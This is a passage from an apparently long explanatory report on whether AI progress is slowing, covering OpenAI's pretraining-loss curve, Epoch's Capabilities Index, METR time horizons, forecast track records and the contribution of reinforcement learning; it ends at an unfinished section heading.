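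Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds a little evidence, because a second developer has now scored well below GPT-4.5. But one result isn't enough to establish a trend, and Microsoft may have used some of the same methods as OpenAI, since it has rights to much of OpenAI's technology.

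None of this strictly confirms the scaling laws. The labs have published loss against release date but not the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2026 runs landed on the old curve or better methods moved it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used comparatively little compute, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Publishing the compute, the amount of training data and the losses of a few abandoned runs would settle most of the argument. OpenAI could also separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by training a series of small models with the 2023 and 2026 recipes at equal compute, then scoring them on the same test set.

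### Could the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. This could happen in several ways, which wouldn't all skew the curve in the same direction.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data, but random error probably doesn't explain the 0.14 drop in loss from o3 to the model at 0.76. Every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. If two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 1, chance would move the gap between their averages by about 0.01 over 10,000 independent tokens, or about 0.03 over 1,000. The sample is too small, however, to draw any conclusion from the difference between 0.904 and 0.902.

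The change of tokenizer is a more serious problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 3 per cent fewer tokens for the test set, a model that predicted the text as well as before would score 3 per cent worse per token. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.94 on the new scale, and GPT-4.5's improvement on it would be 0.06, not 0.034. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, the change of tokenizer partly explains the plateau of 2023 to 2025, and METR's ratio is too high because the earlier decline was steeper than it appeared. The 2024 change can't explain the fall in 2026, however.

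Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which removes the effect of token length:

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The numerator is the total loss over the text, and the text has the same number of bytes under any tokenizer. Converting the published values would require only the token count under each tokenizer and the size of the test set.

Bits per byte would not fix the largest problem, which is that the models learned from different data. A model whose training text resembles the test text will have a low loss on it, whether or not it is better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used multiple-choice tests of ability rather than loss on a fixed dataset to compare small models trained on text collections from different years.

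This objection applies to comparisons among OpenAI's own models as well as between laboratories. The company surely changed its training data many times over four years. The test consists only of code, so if OpenAI put more or better code into its recent models to make them good programming agents, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on history or law. Pachocki concedes the principle. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. He chose the code test because OpenAI relies on it most, and he thinks general text would still allow an informative comparison with the older models. A second curve measured on general text would show how much of the recent fall is specific to code.

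Leakage is also possible. Even if the snapshot is kept out of the training data, a new model's training data may still contain code that closely resembles the test files, because programmers copy and adapt code and AI now writes much of it. Microsoft's result is some evidence against a leak that affected only OpenAI, though the same reservation applies about how independent the two companies are.

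The fall in 2026 is probably real. It is far too large to be chance, the tokenizer change came too early to explain it, and Anthropic's curve bends slightly the same way on a different test. The steepness of the fall is much less certain, and nobody knows yet how far it extends beyond code.

### Which abilities came at which loss

Pachocki believes that pretraining creates a model's abilities, so he matches abilities to points on the curve. GPT-2, he writes, was arguably the first model to consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This led OpenAI to train reasoning models. What he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics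 came below 0.8. He expects more at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At METR's recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months.

This is only a correlation. As the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, OpenAI also expanded reinforcement learning, let its models think for longer and gave them tools. Any quantity that rose over those years would line up with the same abilities. Pachocki also matched abilities to losses after the fact, and even his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test, because some striking new ability is likely to appear in the next year whatever happens to the loss.

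Among OpenAI's own models, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. Pachocki can answer that o3's abilities were already latent in its base model and that reinforcement learning drew them out. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that abilities appear at particular loss thresholds. If an ability can stay hidden at a loss of 0.90 until someone finds the right training, then perhaps the mathematical ability that OpenAI saw at 0.76 was already there at 0.80, or earlier. A loss figure would then show at most that an ability had become possible by that point.

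If ability depended closely on loss, the models' abilities should have risen sharply in early 2026, when their loss fell. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers found no matching break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, or METR's own equivalent. Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and on output tokens in different proportions over time, and both indexes let a model spend many tokens on an answer. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. If it is correct, OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output tokens while pretraining barely improved, and pretraining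 then accounted for part of the progress in 2026 without causing a visible jump in the scores.

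## Have AI capabilities slowed down overall?

The broadest measures of AI ability show no slowdown. On these measures, the best models improved faster after 2024 than before, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. They were still improving at least as quickly in November 2026. But researchers build these measures mostly from tasks that a computer can grade, and AI does much worse on messier work.

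A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) cannot show a long trend, because the best models' scores now often rise from near 0 to near 100 per cent within months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve turns these into an expected score:

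score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a hard one 2.5, and that both have a slope of 4. With the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for three OpenAI models, the formula gives these scores:

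| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 91% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

The two steps in capability are almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.56. Someone who saw only the easy benchmark, where scores rose by 31 points and then by 8, might conclude that progress was stalling. On the hard benchmark, scores rose by 13 points and then by 49, which looks like a sudden leap.

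Epoch AI has only the scores and must work backwards to estimate capability and difficulty. Suppose GPT-4 had taken only the easy benchmark and GPT-5 only the hard one. Their scores of 60 and 65 per cent would look similar. But if GPT-4.5 had taken both, its scores would show how much harder the second benchmark is. Rearranging the formula gives a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty as ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. GPT-4.5 is about 0.6 above the easy benchmark and 0.4 below the hard one, so the hard one is about 1.0 harder. GPT-4 is 0.10 above the easy benchmark and GPT-5 is 0.15 above the hard one, so GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 by 1.0 + 0.15 − 0.10, or 1.05.

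This example assumes the slopes are known, but Ho and colleagues estimated slopes, difficulties and capabilities together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, because the data cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit size. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit in the paper about 24 ECI points.

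In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to the range of scores an AI model might have. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch changed scores for AI models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. However, the S-curve never quite reaches 100 per cent, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement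 affects the results.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. It dated the change to April 2024. Growth in METR's measure of task length, which uses different data, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

The doubling is less certain than it sounds, because the early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The change also came at the end of a year of slow progress, which would make almost any later trend look fast. GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, scored only about 1.5 points more than GPT-4 had 13 months earlier.

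In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the finding more strictly on four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

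On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

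The jump does not account for all of the speedup, because progress did not return to its old pace afterwards. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch AI estimates growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year. At half that rate, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 156. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra.

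A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 154, so the best score rose by about 20 points in twelve months. That is faster than the trend, but the last part of the rise depends on one or two models. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

### METR's time horizons

Nobody can say what 174 points on the ECI means in practice. METR's measure avoids this problem by expressing ability as a length of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. METR combined three sets of tasks because no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress;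 Everyone's Misreading It* in the newsletter Second Thoughts. The shortest tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and at least one took experts almost 24 hours on average.

For each model METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, except that task difficulty is based on human working time instead of other models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour and a β of about 1. A model with those values would complete about a third of two-hour tasks and nine in ten six-minute tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person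 an hour, or that the model itself works for an hour.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's estimate, but they come from different sets of tasks.

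The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed the fast growth in time horizons to developers expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

The horizons are becoming difficult to measure. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range tested, and a few lucky or unlucky results can shift the estimate a long way. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

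Longer tasks narrow the interval but are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's November update relied partly on estimates of how long people would need. If someone estimates 40 hours for a task that would really take 20, every model that completes the task appears more capable than it is.

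### Checkable tasks and messy work

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR took with its tasks but rejected human time as a measure of difficulty. Models in 2025 could still fail to circle the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds. This is a good reason not to apply a time horizon measured on software tasks to all mental work, but within software, human time has predicted models' success reasonably well.

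In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the choice of tasks and of the people timed on them. A computer can score all of the original tasks. None involves working with or against anyone else, few have tight resource limits, and few have serious consequences for a mistake, as METR had also pointed out. Witkin adds that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. That could make the horizons wrong without affecting the trend. If the testers were twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be but would still double every 3.6 months. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length.

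In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI published in 2026 about their own work to find the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. It was about 9 minutes at Google. At OpenAI it was about 16 minutes, after Naam allowed for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

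Some of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the agents short of the extrapolation by a factor of three or four.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the data, and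 staff may have given the agents different work as they improved. But they suggest that the agents' success on long tasks improved much faster than their reliability on short ones.

Their success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of those that required writing code to serve its models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

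METR's November update included work that requires judgement, with mixed results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months. Models are less capable at messy work and may be improving at it more slowly, but these results don't show a plateau.

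Developers also train models for the kinds of test that these measures include, which can inflate scores. A developer can optimise for a particular benchmark, raising its score without improving the model much at other tasks. Epoch AI runs many tests itself to limit selective reporting by developers, but it accepts that some scores are still too high. It sees signs that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more than other developers do. METR kept most of its original problems unpublished so that developers could not train on them.

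Training may instead make models truly better at programming and mathematics, which then shows up in the index as general ability. Ho and colleagues saw signs of specialisation in 2025. Claude models scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which includes images. WeirdML's steady trend also fits this explanation. So the acceleration of 2024 is probably real for coding and mathematics, but nobody has shown that it was as large in other areas.

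### What a straight line means

ECI scores since late 2024 fall roughly on a straight line, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. These trends are compatible because, when Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would make the horizon about seven times longer each year.

A steady rise in the ECI means that the odds of success on a benchmark grow exponentially. Those odds, score / (1 − score), equal e^(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, which multiplies the odds by about nine every year on a benchmark with a slope of 4. The same progress can therefore look steady or explosive, depending on whether one plots the ECI or the odds.

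Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale for measuring progress is the right one. Claims that progress has doubled in speed or hit a wall require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Benchmarks might only show which models are better, not by how much. On a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, the first rare success could matter more than every later improvement in the success rate. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 on its scale to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve.

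Lewis is right that the size of the 2024 acceleration is meaningful only relative to the scale used, since stretching the ECI's axis could make the acceleration disappear. Both measures show that progress sped up, one by 90 per cent and the other by 40 per cent. But both rely heavily on coding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests would be.

But a ranking is enough to rule out a complete stop, because new models still reliably beat old ones. In 2026 they also began to solve open mathematical problems, which earlier models could not. A moderate slowdown is much harder to rule out, because whether one appears could depend on the scale used to measure ability.

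### How forecasts fared

Simple extrapolation gave too low a forecast. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 a year, which implies an ECI score of about 165 for November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174. Traders on the prediction market Manifold did better. In April 2026, traders in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 28 per cent chance to 170 to 175, the most likely range, and about a 45 per cent chance to a higher score.

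The best-known forecast that erred in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. Naam calculates that its figure for the length of real tasks AI can complete was more than 100 times too high. Its authors have nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

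## How much does reinforcement learning add, and how far can it go?

OpenAI's o3 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, yet it scores 22 points higher on a broad index of ability. Most of that gain probably came from reinforcement learning (RL) and from the longer reasoning that RL makes useful. The gain was cheap because developers had previously spent very little on RL. They now spend far more, so further gains depend on more efficient methods, stronger base models and a supply of tasks that a computer can grade.

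### How a model learns from checked answers

RL works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a piece of code that has to pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The model attempts the same problem 16 times. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
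2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in the correct attempts becomes more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

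The model then uses its new parameters on other problems, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. Most versions limit how far one step can shift the probabilities, because large jumps make training unstable.

RL doesn't require example solutions, but the model has to find a solution sometimes. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 will contain a success about 1.6 per cent of the time. RL therefore needs a base model that is already fairly good, and problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for it.

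DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave the first detailed public account of this training at scale when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model without any worked solutions, rewarding only correct answers and a set format. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the share of problems R1-Zero solved in one attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had told it to reason for longer. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the same AIME problems in one attempt.

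Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours. According to figures from Khatri and colleagues, this was only 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining.

### Same loss, different scores

The clearest evidence of what RL adds at the leading laboratories comes from Kaplan, who in December 2026 compared models with nearly equal pretraining loss. IT之家 reports these figures:

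| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch AI's method and much of its data but adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

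GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger pretraining run at about the same time, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with practically no improvement in loss. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, but Kaplan concluded from these results that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's loss figures that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

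Comparing models at equal loss doesn't isolate the effect of RL, mainly because o1 and o3 reason at length before answering and GPT-4o does not. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated how much RL and longer reasoning each contributed when a base model first became a reasoning model. RL gave a notable boost with the length of the reasoning held fixed, but reasoning about 30 times longer gave a much larger one. The two effects can't be fully separated, though, because RL taught the models to use the extra tokens productively.

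The Claude models offer a partial check on Ord's finding that longer reasoning contributes more than half. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the popular name for an October 2024 update, gained 3 points over its predecessor, and neither model had an extended reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another 7. These gains fit Ord's finding, but two upgrades from one company are too few to estimate how much longer reasoning contributes.

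Some of the gain may also have come from training before RL began. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so that loss might not reflect extra training that improved a base model's mathematics. Developers also commonly train on worked examples between pretraining and RL, as DeepSeek did. The 22 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on what RL alone gave o3, and only on benchmarks, which mostly consist of the checkable tasks that RL suits best.

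### S-curves and straight lines

RL has no scaling law as well established as the ones for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of the problems for testing, and measured the share of attempts at these that succeeded. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

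R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 25 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent, and gets halfway between the two after 5,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 2. The pass rate is then 42.5 per cent at 5,000 GPU-hours, 53 per cent at 10,000, 57.9 per cent at 20,000 and 59.5 per cent at 40,000, so the last doubling of compute adds less than two percentage points.

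Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. A developer can therefore learn from a fairly short run whether a longer one is worth paying for.

But each ceiling applies only to one combination of model, method and training problems. In one comparison, calculating the output probabilities with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although this mattered much less once it was combined with the other improvements. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one using a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A flattening curve in one run is therefore a good reason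 to change the training setup, but only weak evidence that RL as a whole is exhausted.

Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes steady, "log-linear" improvement in mathematics, coding and software engineering over thousands of RL steps. The finished model, also called MAI-Thinking-1, solved 97.0 per cent of the 2025 AIME and 52.8 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Its gains didn't come from imitating a stronger model, a common shortcut, because Microsoft did not train it on the outputs of other companies' models and the base model had seen no worked reasoning before RL started.

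Log-linear gains already involve diminishing returns. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds 10 points, the next 10 points take 9,000 more steps. The trend also has to flatten as the score nears 100, and the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared how well a straight line and an S-curve fit the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps and found that the two often fitted almost equally well. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics problems followed the straight line more closely, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both curves predicted mathematics scores reliably but did worse on coding and planning. Microsoft's result and Khatri's are therefore compatible,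 since Microsoft's runs may have stopped before the curve levelled off.

### Ord's case that the cheap gains are over

Ord used the slope of these lines to estimate how much compute further gains require. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, each covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. More compute at answer time raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. More RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, about half the slope. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

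By this estimate, ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it think for three times as long. According to two earlier estimates, one by Epoch AI, the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute from one GPT generation to the next gives about the same gain as a thousandfold increase in compute at answer time. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answer-time compute for the same gain, so Ord estimates that matching one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL. He thinks this is because RL gives the model so little information. An attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single score, and he calculates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

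Developers could still afford to scale up RL because they had started with so little. Suppose pretraining costs 100 and RL costs 1. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110. Once RL also costs 100, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that RL already cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 in July 2025. That October, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

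The arithmetic about budgets is hard to dispute, but the millionfold figure is very uncertain. Ord took the slopes from charts of results on one contest, with no numbers on the horizontal axes, and combined them with another rough estimate. If RL compute had to grow by 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as thinking time, rather than twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000.

A stronger reply is that developers do not have to repeat the same training at a larger size. They have a strong financial incentive to find methods that get more from each attempt, and Khatri's study shows that there was a lot of room for such improvements in 2025. Ord's curves also leave out improvements in the base model, since o1 and o3 had the same loss. Scout's results suggest a better base model can need much less RL to reach a given score, and OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026.

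Expensive RL can also be worth the money, because developers pay for training once but pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If pretraining and RL each cost 100, ten times as much RL adds 900 to the bill. Getting the same benefit from three times as much thinking adds twice the model's lifetime running costs. RL is therefore cheaper if those running costs would otherwise exceed 450, or 2.25 times the original cost of training. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a popular model could plausibly pass that threshold.

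Later results fit a moderate version of Ord's argument. Scores on the Epoch index kept rising quickly through 2026, so progress continued even if further gains from RL began to take much more compute. If the modest training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models includes RL, they improved without the enormous increases in RL compute that Ord's slope would require. But the laboratories haven't published how much RL went into these models, so outsiders can't check whether the slope has changed.

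### Does RL create ability or bring it out?

If RL only draws out abilities that pretraining created, as Pachocki believes, the base model will eventually limit progress in RL.

The best-known evidence for this view is from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

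pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The RL models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. The base models could also already produce the kind of reasoning found in the RL models' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new reasoning patterns.

RL can make a model much more useful by raising its score with one attempt, yet narrow the range of problems it can solve, so that the base model scores higher with many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent of the time. Its average score with one attempt is 15.5 per cent, but with 1,000 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After RL, the model solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its score with one attempt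 rises to 45 per cent, but with 1,000 attempts it cannot exceed 50 per cent.

One objection is that a base model given many attempts may get credit for correct answers that it reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues marked the reasoning as well as the final answer, and this can change which model scores higher. Another objection is that the RL was too short. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) contradicts Yue's team in its title. A curriculum gives the model tasks in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could help with problems the model can't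 solve at first, because practice on easier ones may raise its chance of success above zero.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same models. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher score with one attempt and a lower score with 1,024, as Yue's team had reported. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised Qwen3's score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. On a set of programming contest problems, adding 5,000 coding tasks to the training reversed the direction of the change.

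They also compared how the models solved problems, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the RL model 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to that question. In one coding problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used binary search, which is much faster on long lists. This is weak evidence that the RL model invented new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time. Cheng's team also proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has.

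So small models after modest amounts of RL mostly get better at choosing among things they could already do. That matters less for the scaling-wall argument than it might seem, because most of these experiments use short problems, and small errors compound on long ones. A base model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a 1,000-step task without error about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9 per cent, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. No feasible amount of sampling from the base model would have produced the finished work, even though it could already do every step. For long tasks, it therefore makes little practical difference whether RL adds new abilities or brings out latent ones.

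The base model still matters a great deal, as Scout's faster progress shows. Pretraining affects how much RL can achieve and how much compute it needs, so the gains from each are hard to separate.

### Where the training tasks come from

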